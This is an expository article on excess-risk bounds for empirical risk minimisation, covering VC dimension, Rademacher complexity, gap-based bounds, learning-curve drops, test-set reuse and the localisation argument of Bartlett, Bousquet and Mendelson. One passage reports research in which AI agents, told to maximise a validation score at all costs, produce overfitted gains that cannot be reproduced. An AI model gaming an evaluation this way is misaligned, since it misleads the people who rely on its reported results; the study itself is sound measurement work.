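# Localisation of excess risk in empirical risk minimisation: when the complexity of the hypothesis class stops mattering

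## Risk, excess risk and the size of a class

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the most common way to learn a prediction rule from examples. It takes a fixed collection of candidate rules and chooses the one with the smallest average error on a sample of past cases. Least-squares regression works this way, and so, roughly, does the training of a neural network. With enough candidates, one of them will fit the sample well by luck, and that luck does not carry over to new cases. Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began around 1970, quantifies this problem. The classical measure of it grows with the size of the whole collection, even though ERM ends up using only one rule from it.

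### A small prediction task

A courier firm wants to predict whether a parcel will arrive late, knowing only the distance it has to travel. It considers only rules that predict "late" when the distance exceeds some threshold. It has records of the distance and outcome for $n$ past parcels. Everything below assumes that these records are independent draws from a distribution $P$, and that future parcels come from the same $P$.

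The *loss* $\ell_f(Z)$ of a predictor $f$ on a record $Z$ is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. (Regression uses other losses, such as the squared error. In this section every loss lies between 0 and 1.) The *risk* of $f$ is its expected loss on a new parcel, and the *empirical risk* is its average loss on the sample:

$$P\ell_f = \mathbb{E}\,\ell_f(Z), \qquad P_n\ell_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_f(Z_i).$$

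$P$ in front of a function means expectation, and $P_n$ means the average over the $n$ records. The *hypothesis class* $F$ is the set of predictors the firm can choose from, here the thresholds. Its *best member* $f^*$ has the lowest risk, but the firm cannot tell which member this is. ERM returns the member $\hat f$ with the lowest empirical risk, which the firm can compute. The *excess risk* of $\hat f$ is $P\ell_{\hat f} - P\ell_{f^*}$.

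Suppose the best threshold is 400 km and misjudges 20% of parcels, while ERM picks 412 km, which misjudges 20.3%. The excess risk is the difference, 0.003. It does not include the 20%: distance alone may be a poor guide to lateness, and more data won't change that. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) calls this difference regret. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) calls it estimation error and reserves "excess risk" for the comparison with the best of all possible functions, including those outside the class. That broader comparison gives a reason to use a large class, since adding members can lower the risk of the best one but never raise it.

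### Twice the largest deviation

The classical bound on excess risk takes three lines. Add and subtract the two empirical risks:

$$P\ell_{\hat f} - P\ell_{f^*} = \big(P\ell_{\hat f} - P_n\ell_{\hat f}\big) + \big(P_n\ell_{\hat f} - P_n\ell_{f^*}\big) + \big(P_n\ell_{f^*} - P\ell_{f^*}\big).$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat f$ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. Each of the other two is at most $D = \sup_{f\in F}|P\ell_f - P_n\ell_f|$, the largest deviation between risk and empirical risk over the class, so the excess risk of ERM is at most $2D$.

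The first bracket concerns only $\hat f$, but we bound it over the whole class because $\hat f$ depends on the sample. For a predictor fixed in advance, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the risk and lies close to it. The empirical risk of $\hat f$ tends to be too low, because $\hat f$ was chosen to minimise it on that same sample. Controlling every member of the class at once is crude, but it works whichever member is chosen.

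Suppose now that the class has $M$ members. For a single fixed $f$, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean) gives a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ that risk and empirical risk differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The probability that this happens to at least one of the $M$ members is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

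$$P\ell_{\hat f} - P\ell_{f^*} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the standard textbook argument, and *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) covers it in detail. For the courier, take $n = 10{,}000$ records and $\delta = 0.05$. Thresholds at every whole kilometre up to 1,000 give $M = 1{,}000$ and a bound of about 0.046. Thresholds at every metre give $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ and a bound of about 0.059. Making the class a thousand times larger raises the bound by only a little over a quarter, because the bound depends on $M$ only through a logarithm. Even with $M = 2$ the bound is 0.030.

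The effect on the number of records the firm needs is less mild. To reduce the bound to 0.01, it needs about 212,000 records for the kilometre grid and 350,000 for the metre grid, and each further halving of the bound quadruples these numbers.

### Size when the class is infinite

If the firm allows every real number as a threshold, $M$ is infinite and the formula gives no useful result. But on 10,000 recorded distances, these thresholds produce at most 10,001 different patterns of predictions, because moving a threshold between two neighbouring distances changes no prediction.

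The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number $d$ of points that the class can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a threshold can label a single distance either way, but no threshold labels the shorter of two distances "late" and the longer "on time". Intervals on the line have VC dimension 2, and rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have 4. When $d$ is finite, the class produces at most $(en/d)^d$ of the $2^n$ possible patterns on $n > d+1$ points, and this bound is polynomial in $n$. The dimension then takes the place of $\log M$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that in binary classification a sample of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ brings every empirical risk in the class within $\varepsilon$ of the risk, and that no sample of smaller order suffices for all distributions.

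The kilometre grid and the metre grid both have VC dimension 1, so the increase from 0.046 to 0.059 came from the method of proof, which added up a million failure probabilities even though neighbouring thresholds nearly always fail together. Counting a class's parameters is no more reliable than counting its members. The family of predictors built from $\sin(\theta x)$ has one parameter, $\theta$, but infinite VC dimension.

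*Rademacher complexity* measures size on the actual distribution instead of on the worst set of points. Toss a fair coin for each record to get signs $\sigma_i = \pm 1$, and ask how well the losses of some member can line up with these meaningless signs:

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\ell_f(Z_i).$$

A class with one predictor has complexity zero, since the signs average out, and a class that can produce any pattern of zeros and ones has complexity 1/2. The definition also applies to the predictors themselves. For example, the class of linear functions $x \mapsto \langle w, x\rangle$ with $w$ and $x$ of length at most 1 has complexity at most $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the number of coordinates.

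The link to $D$ uses an imaginary second sample, on which the expected average loss of $f$ equals its risk. The expected value of $\sup_f (P\ell_f - P_n\ell_f)$ is therefore at most that of the largest difference, over $f$, between the average losses on the two samples. Swapping the $i$-th records of the samples does not change their joint distribution, so a coin flip can set the sign of the difference between each pair of losses. The signed sum then splits into one part for each sample, and each part contributes at most $R_n$. The best member $f^*$ does not depend on the sample, so its deviation has expected value zero, and the expected excess risk of ERM is at most $2R_n$.

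This yields a figure for the courier when all real thresholds are allowed. Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of a finite set of patterns. Applied to $n+1$ patterns of zeros and ones, it gives $R_n \le \sqrt{\log(n+1)/(2n)}$, and so an expected excess risk of at most 0.043 at $n = 10{,}000$. (The 0.046 above was a guarantee for 95% of samples, while 0.043 bounds an average over samples.) Replacing one record changes the largest deviation by at most $1/n$, so the deviation stays close to its average, which turns bounds on the average into bounds with high probability. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains a computer-checked version of this argument.

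### Why the bound is slow, and what it wastes

With any of these measures of size, the bound is still at least of order $1/\sqrt n$. If a fixed threshold has a risk of 0.20, its empirical risk on 10,000 records will typically differ from 0.20 by about $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/10{,}000} = 0.004$. The largest deviation $D$ over the class is at least as large as the deviation of any one member. So $2D$ shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, however simple the class, as long as some member's loss varies from record to record.

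The excess risk itself may be far smaller, because the step to $2D$ ignores two facts. One is that most hypotheses in the class have almost no chance of minimising the empirical risk. Suppose a threshold of 5 km, which labels nearly every parcel "late", has risk 0.75. For ERM to prefer it to the 400 km threshold, the difference between their empirical risks would have to deviate from the true difference by at least 0.55, which by Hoeffding's inequality has probability below $10^{-650}$. Yet the supremum still includes the 5 km threshold. In *Local Rademacher complexities*, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) identify this as the defect of the global complexity and instead compute the complexity only near a chosen centre.

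The other waste lies in bounding the deviations of $\hat f$ and $f^*$ separately, when both come from the same records. Dropping only the middle bracket of the decomposition leaves what van der Laan calls the basic inequality:

$$P\ell_{\hat f} - P\ell_{f^*} \le (P_n - P)(\ell_{f^*} - \ell_{\hat f}).$$

When ERM compares two thresholds, the relevant fluctuation is that of the *difference* in their losses. The thresholds at 400 and 412 km give different predictions only for parcels between the two distances. If those are 2% of all parcels, the average difference fluctuates by at most about 0.0014, compared with 0.004 for each empirical risk alone, and by less still if the thresholds are closer. A bound that treats this fluctuation as a constant stays at $1/\sqrt n$ however close ERM gets to the best member.

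So the classical bound is pessimistic for any particular firm with its particular parcels, but not for the worst possible firm. As Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin recall, for every method that picks a member of a class with VC dimension $d$, there is a distribution for which the excess risk is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. A better bound therefore requires an assumption about $P$ or about the problem.

### Slow and fast, uniform and universal

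A *slow rate* is an excess risk that falls like $1/\sqrt n$. A *fast rate* is anything quicker, typically $1/n$. Leaving constants aside, reaching an excess risk of 0.001 takes a million records at the slow rate and a thousand at the fast one. van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, trace the distinction to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who obtained $1/n$ when some member of the class makes no errors and $1/\sqrt n$ otherwise. If one threshold separated late parcels from punctual ones perfectly, ERM on 10,000 records would have an excess risk below 0.0004 with probability 95%, less than a hundredth of the 0.046 above.

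Intermediate rates are also possible. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) uses an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to describe how closely the variance of the loss difference follows the excess risk. The leading term of its bound decreases as $n^{-1/(2-\alpha)}$, which is the slow rate at $\alpha = 0$ and the fast rate at $\alpha = 1$.

Guarantees with the same rate can differ in whether their constants depend on the distribution $P$. A guarantee with rate $r(n)$ is *uniform* if there is a constant $C$ such that the expected excess risk is at most $C\,r(n)$ for all $P$ and all $n$. It is *universal* if for each $P$ there are constants $C$ and $c$, which may depend on $P$, such that the expected excess risk is at most $C\,r(cn)$ for all $n$. All the bounds derived so far are uniform.

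The order of the quantifiers greatly changes the answers. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) points out that a uniform guarantee has to hold even if the worst distribution changes with the sample size. Suppose the firm has only two thresholds to choose from. For each $n$ there is a distribution under which their risks differ by about $1/\sqrt n$. This difference is as small as the noise in the sample, so ERM often picks the wrong threshold and has an excess risk of about $1/\sqrt n$. But the distribution $P$ of real parcels does not change as the firm collects more records, so the difference between the two risks stays the same while the noise shrinks, and wrong choices soon become very rare.

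Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, worked out the universal rates of ERM for binary classification in the noisy case, where no member of the class need be perfect. Leaving aside classes with fewer than three members, there are only three possibilities:

| Hypothesis class | Uniform rate | Universal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | $n^{-1/2}$ | $e^{-n}$ |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | $n^{-1/2}$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ |
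| Infinite VC dimension | none | arbitrarily slow |

Here $o(n^{-1/2})$ means that the excess risk shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. In the middle row, this guarantee cannot be strengthened, because for any rate even slightly faster than $1/\sqrt n$, there is a distribution under which ERM's excess risk is at or above that rate for infinitely many $n$. A $1/n$ rate on an infinite class with noisy data therefore always requires a condition that some distributions violate.

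The exponential rate in the first row is also less useful than it seems, because it depends on a quantity $\varepsilon$ that the firm does not know. For a finite class with a perfect member, Bousquet and colleagues bound the probability that ERM returns an imperfect one by $M(1-\varepsilon)^n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest risk among the imperfect members. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a few hundred records are enough even for a million thresholds, but if it is 0.00001, 10,000 records are far too few.

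## Choosing among finitely many predictors when one is clearly best

A finite class with one clearly best member is the simplest case in which the rate does not depend on class size. Take $M$ predictors with losses between 0 and 1, and suppose one of them, $f^*$, has a lower risk than all the others. The *gap* $\Delta$ is the difference in risk between $f^*$ and the next best member. For example, the courier firm might be choosing among $M$ commercial forecasting programs. If the best misjudges 20% of parcels and the next best 25%, then $\Delta = 0.05$.

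### The probability of picking a wrong member

ERM returns a wrong member $f$ only if $f$ does at least as well as $f^*$ on the sample. Let $X_i$ be the loss of $f$ on record $i$ minus the loss of $f^*$ on the same record. These differences lie between $-1$ and 1, and their mean is the excess risk of $f$, which is at least $\Delta$. So ERM can choose $f$ only if the average of the $X_i$ falls short of its mean by $\Delta$ or more. For quantities that range over an interval of length 2, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of such a shortfall by $e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. Adding up the probabilities for the $M-1$ wrong members gives

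$$\Pr(\hat f \ne f^*) \le M e^{-n\Delta^2/2}.$$

Excess risk never exceeds 1 here, so the right-hand side also bounds the expected excess risk.

Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, prove a version for squared error with $1/8$ in the exponent instead of $1/2$. They require the empirical risks to differ by at least half the true difference, whereas ERM picks correctly whenever they differ in the right direction. Their version also covers exact ties for the lowest risk. ERM then returns one of the tied members, which has no excess risk, and $\Delta$ is the gap in risk between the tied members and the next best.

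With $\Delta = 0.05$ the bound takes these values:

| Records | $M = 1{,}000$ | $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 82 | 82,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.55 | 553 |
| 10,000 | 0.0037 | 3.7 |
| 15,000 | 0.000007 | 0.0072 |

At 2,000 records, the bound on the probability is above 1 for both classes, so it is uninformative. It falls below 1% at about 9,200 records for a thousand programs and about 14,700 for a million.

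The class size $M$ multiplies the bound but does not enter the exponent. The bound first drops below 1 at $2\log(M)/\Delta^2$ records, which is about 5,500 for the smaller class and 11,100 for the larger. After that, every further 1,840 records reduce it by a factor of ten, whatever $M$ is.

The classical bound already gives part of this result. For a thousand programs and a failure probability of 1%, it falls below 0.05 at about 9,800 records. Every program other than $f^*$ has an excess risk of at least 0.05, so with that many records ERM selects $f^*$ with probability at least 99%. At 40,000 records, however, the classical bound is still 0.025, while the gap bound on the expected excess risk is below $10^{-18}$.

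### Sorting members by excess risk

The derivation treats every wrong member as if it were only $\Delta$ worse than $f^*$. Most members of a large class are usually much worse than that, and a sample exposes them sooner. Sort the wrong members into groups, with $Q_j$ members of excess risk $\varepsilon_j$ in group $j$. The same steps then give

$$\Pr(\hat f \ne f^*) \le \sum_j Q_j\, e^{-n\varepsilon_j^2/2}.$$

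Suppose that of the million programs, ten have an excess risk of 0.05, another 990 have 0.10, and the remaining 999,000 or so have 0.30. At 2,000 records the three groups contribute 0.82, 0.045 and less than $10^{-30}$ to the refined bound. The firm still can't be confident of having the best program, but with probability above 95% it has one within 0.05 of the best. The plain bound at the same sample size was 82,000. The refined bound falls to 1% at about 5,500 records, compared with 14,700 for the plain bound.

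A group of $Q$ members with excess risk $\varepsilon$ stops mattering after roughly $2\log(Q)/\varepsilon^2$ records. That is about 310 records for the 999,000 bad programs and 1,840 for the ten near-best ones. It would take $10^{36}$ bad programs to delay ERM as long as the ten near-best ones do. This is the simplest form of localisation. The near-best set determines the late part of the learning curve, and the rest of the class can only lengthen the burn-in, the sample size at which the bound starts to hold.

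### Learning curves with sudden drops

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, applied this counting argument to classes that grow with the sample. Their method comes from physics, which predicts the behaviour of large systems by counting their possible states. For each error level, they compared the logarithm of the number of members at that level (the "entropy") with the strength of the evidence against such a member in $n$ records (the "energy"). The largest error at which the two are equal is an upper bound on the error of ERM.

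One example is the Ising perceptron, which adds up $N$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of $+1$ or $-1$, and predicts "yes" if the total is positive. The class has $2^N$ members. Suppose that one of them, the correct perceptron, generates the labels, and that the inputs favour no direction. Nearly all members then have about half their weights wrong and err about half the time, and about $N$ records suffice to rule them out. The members that take longest to rule out have about 15% of their weights wrong and an error near 0.25. There are far fewer of them, but ruling them out takes about $1.448N$ records. Closer still to the correct perceptron, the number of members falls faster than the evidence each record gives against them, so the same $1.448N$ records rule those out too.

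The bound on the error therefore falls slowly to about a quarter and then drops to zero at 1.448 records per weight. With 10,000 weights, this means about 14,500 records for perfect learning, whereas a bound based on a plain count of all $2^N$ members requires about 1.1 million. Non-rigorous calculations by physicists place the true drop at 1.245 records per weight for a learner that picks at random among the perceptrons that fit the sample.

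Whether the bound drops suddenly depends on how many members lie at each distance from the best one, and so on which member is best. Haussler and colleagues show this with a class of rules, each of which answers "yes" when every variable in some subset of $N$ yes-or-no variables is true. If the correct answer is always "yes", about $\log_2 N$ random examples are enough to learn it, or ten for a thousand variables, but if it is always "no", the bound declines only gradually.

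When no member is perfect, the strength of the evidence also depends on how often a wrong member disagrees with $f^*$, as it did for the thresholds at 400 and 412 km. For a classifier $f$ that disagrees with $f^*$ on a fraction $\rho$ of cases and has excess risk $\varepsilon$, the probability that $f$ does at least as well on the sample is at most

$$\Big(1-\rho+\sqrt{\rho^2-\varepsilon^2}\Big)^n.$$

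At $\rho = 1$ this is essentially Hoeffding's bound. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the exponent is almost eleven times larger than at $\rho = 1$. If all the wrong programs had these values, the firm would need about 850 records for a thousand programs and 1,370 for a million, instead of 9,200 and 14,700.

Haussler and colleagues work through an Ising perceptron whose inputs carry random noise, so that even the best member errs. Perceptrons with nearly the same risk as $f^*$ also make nearly the same predictions. With $\alpha$ records per weight, the bound on the excess risk for large $\alpha$ depends on which of these facts the proof uses:

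| | Ignoring disagreement with $f^*$ | Using disagreement with $f^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the whole class | $\alpha^{-1/2}$ | $\alpha^{-2/3}$ |
| Counting members at each error level | $(\log\alpha)/\alpha$ | $((\log\alpha)/\alpha)^2$ |

All four entries describe the same learner on the same problem. The sudden drop is weaker but still present when the best predictor's risk is below about 2%, and above that the curve is smooth.

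Using this theory requires knowing how many predictors in the class lie at each error level, which requires knowing the distribution of the inputs. The theory also covers only finite classes, and a drop in an upper bound does not prove a drop in the actual error. However, Haussler and colleagues show that the bound is close to the best possible given only those counts.

An infinite class usually has no gap between the best predictor and the rest. The courier's thresholds, for example, can be worse than the best by an arbitrarily small amount. *Error Exponent in Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hendel and Feder, 2024) replaces the gap with a condition called stability, which requires that no predictor near $f^*$ does better than $f^*$ on any case. Its example carries over to the courier. Suppose distances are spread evenly up to 1,000 km, and parcels are late exactly when they travel between 500 and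 900 km, because longer journeys go by air. The best threshold, 500 km, misjudges 10% of parcels. A threshold of 510 km makes the same mistakes and more.

The serious alternative is never to predict "late", which misjudges 40% of parcels. ERM ends up near it only if the sample holds at least as many parcels beyond 900 km as between 500 and 900 km, which by the formula above has probability at most $0.9^n$. Otherwise ERM learns as fast as if a perfect threshold existed. Hendel and Feder find that, for small $\delta$, the probability of an excess risk above $\delta$ shrinks like $e^{-n\delta/4}$, where the classical exponent is $n\delta^2/32$. The new exponent is 800 times larger at $\delta = 0.01$ and does not depend on the size of the class.

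### Many trained models, one test set

Picking the model with the highest score on a shared test set is ERM over a finite class, with the test questions as the records. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks with scores for 173 models. With those numbers, the gap bound guarantees the right choice at 99% confidence only if the best model leads by at least about 20 percentage points. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points.

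Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic here, but a less pessimistic method also leaves the order unsettled. Xu and colleagues repeatedly redrew tasks from the benchmark and ranked the models again. The two tied leaders each came first in about 30% of the redraws and the third model in 26%, and the leading tier contained 13 statistically indistinguishable models. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal models does little harm, since the excess risk is only the difference between them. However, the leaders' published score of 79.2% is an estimated 0.9 points too high, because a model that comes first has usually had some luck with the tasks. Among tied models, this inflation shrinks like one over the square root of the number of tasks, far more slowly than the probability of a wrong choice shrinks when there is a clear gap.

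Trained models also resemble one another, which reduces their effective number. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images.

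A union bound with exact binomial probabilities shows that a test set of 50,000 images can score 257,397 models of typical accuracy with every score within one percentage point of the truth, at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would allow about 550. Taking the similarity between models into account raises the number about fourfold. It rises to about $10^8$ under the further assumption that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, though ImageNet models do not satisfy that assumption exactly. In the general theorem, the main term depends on the size of a smaller set of representative models, chosen so that every model resembles one of them. The full number of models appears only in a term multiplied by the rate of disagreement.

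Similarity matters even more for choosing the best classifier. Suppose the best classifier is one percentage point more accurate than every other on the 50,000 images. By the disagreement formula above, the bound on the probability of a wrong choice reaches 5% at about 36 competitors if the similarity is 0.62, and at about 880,000 if it is 0.85.

These calculations assume that developers fix their models before seeing any test scores. In practice they look at the scores and adjust, so the union bound must cover every model they might have submitted under any sequence of scores. A test set of $n$ questions can return $n+1$ different scores, so $k$ rounds can lead to as many as $(n+1)^{k-1}$ models. With 50,000 images, the bound guarantees scores within about 0.9 points of the true accuracy for a hundred models fixed in advance, but only within about 10 points after a hundred adaptive rounds.

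Reusing test sets has caused less trouble in practice than this worst case allows. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in 2019, accuracy fell, but the models that were better on the old sets were generally better on the new ones too. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had offered one explanation in 2015: developers react mainly when a model clearly beats the previous best, so they learn little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when a benchmark scores several criteria and users may weight them as they like. The test-set size needed for $k$ submissions grows like $\log k$ with a fixed number of criteria, but like $\sqrt k$ once there are on the order of $\log k$ criteria. Their deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks produced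 many false winners, but how often this happens in ordinary development is still an open question.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested another explanation, that successful strategies have short descriptions. They let AI agents improve models on eight datasets by repeatedly consulting a validation set. They then condensed each strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation data. The fresh agent roughly matched or beat the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. For the fresh agent's model, the union bound only has to cover the possible short prompts, however many models the first agent tried, but this bound doesn't apply directly to the original model. When they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints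 overfitted badly, and none of those gains could be reproduced from a 128-token description.

The most direct measurement is in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), for which Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings for an architecture and kept the one that scored best on either a validation set or the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated the average score for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, though in 35 of them by less than the variation between runs. Random search is a mild form of reuse, since no trial depends on earlier results, and a more adaptive search might do more damage. Each benchmark's top-ranked architecture was the same either way. Only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings swapped places, and their average scores differed by 0.30 and 0.14 points,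 compared with run-to-run variation of about 1.3 and 0.9 points.

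## The localisation argument of Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson

For infinite classes, such as all linear functions of ten features, Bartlett and colleagues replaced the count of members at each level of excess risk with the Rademacher complexity of only the members near $f^*$.

The argument is iterative. Suppose ERM's excess risk is at most some amount. Under a condition on the problem, its losses then nearly coincide with those of $f^*$, so the difference between the two losses has a small variance. A sample estimates the mean of a low-variance quantity accurately, so the excess risk must be smaller than first assumed. Repeating the argument with the smaller bound improves it by less each time, and the bound converges to a value that, for many classes, is of order $1/n$.

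### Loss differences and the variance condition

Let $g_f = \ell_f - \ell_{f^*}$ be the loss difference of $f$. Its mean $Pg_f$ is the excess risk of $f$, and its sample average $P_ng_f$ is at most zero when $f$ is the function ERM selects. By the basic inequality, any bound on how far $Pg_f$ can exceed $P_ng_f$ also bounds the excess risk of ERM.

Localising the losses themselves gives a much weaker bound. A loss between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so members with small risk have small variance without any further assumption. From this alone, Bartlett and colleagues bound the excess risk by $c(\sqrt{L^*r^*} + r^*)$, where $c$ is a constant, $L^*$ is the risk of the best member and $r^*$ is a complexity term, derived below, that is often close to $1/n$. If the best threshold misjudges 20% of parcels and $r^* = 0.001$, the square root is 0.014 and dominates. The bound again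 has the slow rate because no threshold has a small risk. By contrast, the difference $g_f$ is zero at $f = f^*$ even when $f^*$ has a large risk.

Differences can be negative, however, so a small mean no longer guarantees a small variance. The *variance condition*, also called the Bernstein condition, fills this hole. It requires a constant $B$ such that

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_f) \le B\,Pg_f \quad\text{for every } f \in F.$$

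Bartlett and colleagues trace this way of treating the noisy case to Massart (2000), *Some applications of concentration inequalities to statistics*. For the courier, the thresholds at 400 and 412 km disagree on 2% of parcels and differ in risk by 0.003, so $B$ must be at least about 6.7. That value also works for thresholds arbitrarily close to 400 km if parcels are late 57.5% of the time just beyond 400 km and 42.5% of the time just short of it. If the probability of lateness passes smoothly through one half at 400 km, the excess risk shrinks faster than the disagreement as the threshold approaches 400 km, and no $B$ works.

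The 2005 paper puts the condition on predictions instead of losses. It assumes that a best member exists, that changing a prediction by $t$ changes the loss by at most $Lt$, and that

$$P(f-f^*)^2 \le B\,P(\ell_f - \ell_{f^*}) \quad\text{for every } f \in F.$$

Together these conditions give $Pg_f^2 \le L^2P(f-f^*)^2 \le BL^2\,Pg_f$, which is the variance condition with constant $BL^2$. Squared error over a convex class satisfies them with $L = 2$ and $B = 1$ if every prediction is within 1 of the target.

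This version forces the best member to be unique. If $h$ has the same risk as $f^*$, the right-hand side is zero for $h$, so $P(h-f^*)^2 = 0$ and the two make the same prediction except on a set of inputs of probability zero. Massart's version, which is stated in terms of losses, is slightly more permissive. For example, if the outcome is always 0, the constant predictions $+1$ and $-1$ have the same squared error on every record. This tie satisfies the condition on losses but violates the condition on predictions, even though both predictors are equally good.

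Bartlett and colleagues require one $B$ that works for every distribution. Under squared error, this excludes every finite class in which two predictors differ anywhere. If all the data are at an input where they differ, and the outcome is halfway between two neighbouring predictions, the predictors making those predictions tie for lowest risk. But the proof uses only the actual distribution $P$, so a gap $\Delta$ in risk under $P$ between the best member and the rest is enough. With losses between 0 and 1, $Pg_f^2$ is at most 1 and $Pg_f$ is at least $\Delta$ for every member other than the best, so the condition on losses holds with $B = 1/\Delta$. For the forecasting programs, $\Delta = 0.05$ gives $B = 20$.

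### Why a small variance helps

The probabilistic tool is Theorem 2.1 of the paper, a consequence of an inequality that Michel Talagrand proved in the 1990s. Let $G$ be a class of functions with values between $a$ and $b$ and variance at most $r$. For any $x > 0$ and $\alpha > 0$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-x}$,

$$\sup_{g\in G}(Pg - P_ng) \le 2(1+\alpha)R_n(G) + \sqrt{\frac{2rx}{n}} + (b-a)\Big(\frac13+\frac1\alpha\Big)\frac{x}{n}.$$

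The term with $R_n(G)$, the Rademacher complexity of $G$, bounds the average size of the largest deviation. The rest covers unlucky samples.

With 10,000 records, $x = 3$ (a probability of 95%), $\alpha = 1$ and loss differences between $-1$ and 1, the last term is 0.0008. The square-root term is 0.024 if the variance can be as large as 1, 0.0035 if it is at most 0.02, and 0.0008 if it is at most 0.001. The theorem therefore improves on simpler inequalities for subsets of low variance, but not for the full class, where the variance can be large.

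The complexity term also shrinks on such subsets. The *local Rademacher complexity* at radius $r$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class members $f$ with $P(f-f^*)^2 \le r$, or of their loss differences. For thresholds that disagree with the best one on at most 2% of parcels, each loss difference is nonzero on at most about 200 of the 10,000 records. A sum of 200 random signs is typically about 14 away from zero, so the local complexity is of the order of $14/10{,}000 = 0.0014$. For the whole class, the sums can include thousands of records, and the complexity is nearer 0.01.

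*Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization* (Koltchinskii, 2006) includes a short calculation that bounds the local complexity of a linear space of functions of dimension $d$. Choose a basis $e_1,\dots,e_d$ that is orthonormal under $P$ and write $f - f^* = \sum_i a_ie_i$. The condition $P(f-f^*)^2 \le r$ then means $\sum_i a_i^2 \le r$. The correlation of $f - f^*$ with the random signs is $\sum_i a_is_i$, where $s_i$ is the signed average of $e_i$ over the sample. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt r\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$. Each $s_i^2$ has mean $1/n$, so the local complexity is at most $\sqrt{rd/n}$. At $r = 1$ this bound is $\sqrt{d/n}$, the slow rate.

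Bartlett and Mendelson (2006), in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, point out that cruder tools than Talagrand's inequality give the same leading term. In most such results, Talagrand's inequality only improves the dependence on the failure probability $\delta$, from polynomial to logarithmic in $1/\delta$. The inequality requires bounded functions.

### Going round the loop

Set $B = L = 1$ and leave out constants and confidence terms for now. If we know that $P(\hat f-f^*)^2 \le r$, the deviation bound gives an excess risk of at most $\psi(r) = \sqrt{rd/n}$. By the condition on predictions, $P(\hat f-f^*)^2$ is then also at most $\psi(r)$, and this becomes the new radius. With $d = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, starting from $r = 1$, the radii are

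$$1 \to 0.032 \to 0.0056 \to 0.0024 \to 0.0015 \to \cdots \to 0.001.$$

In this idealised calculation, the first step gives the global complexity, $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is a slow rate. Repeating the step converges to the fast rate $d/n$, the positive solution of $r = \sqrt{rd/n}$.

For the general case, Bartlett and colleagues require the upper bound $\psi$ to be *sub-root*, meaning that it is nonnegative, never decreases, and grows slowly enough that $\psi(r)/\sqrt r$ never increases. Apart from the zero function, every such $\psi$ has exactly one positive solution of $\psi(r) = r$, the *fixed point* $r^*$. Above $r^*$, $\psi(r)$ is less than $r$, so another pass improves the bound until the radius reaches $r^*$. Each pass replaces the ratio of the current radius to $r^*$ by at most its square root, so four passes reduce a ratio of 1,000 to at most about 1.5, and seven bring the radius within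 10% of $r^*$. van der Laan calls the solution the critical radius and organises most modern proofs of ERM rates into three steps: the basic inequality, a local concentration bound and the fixed-point argument.

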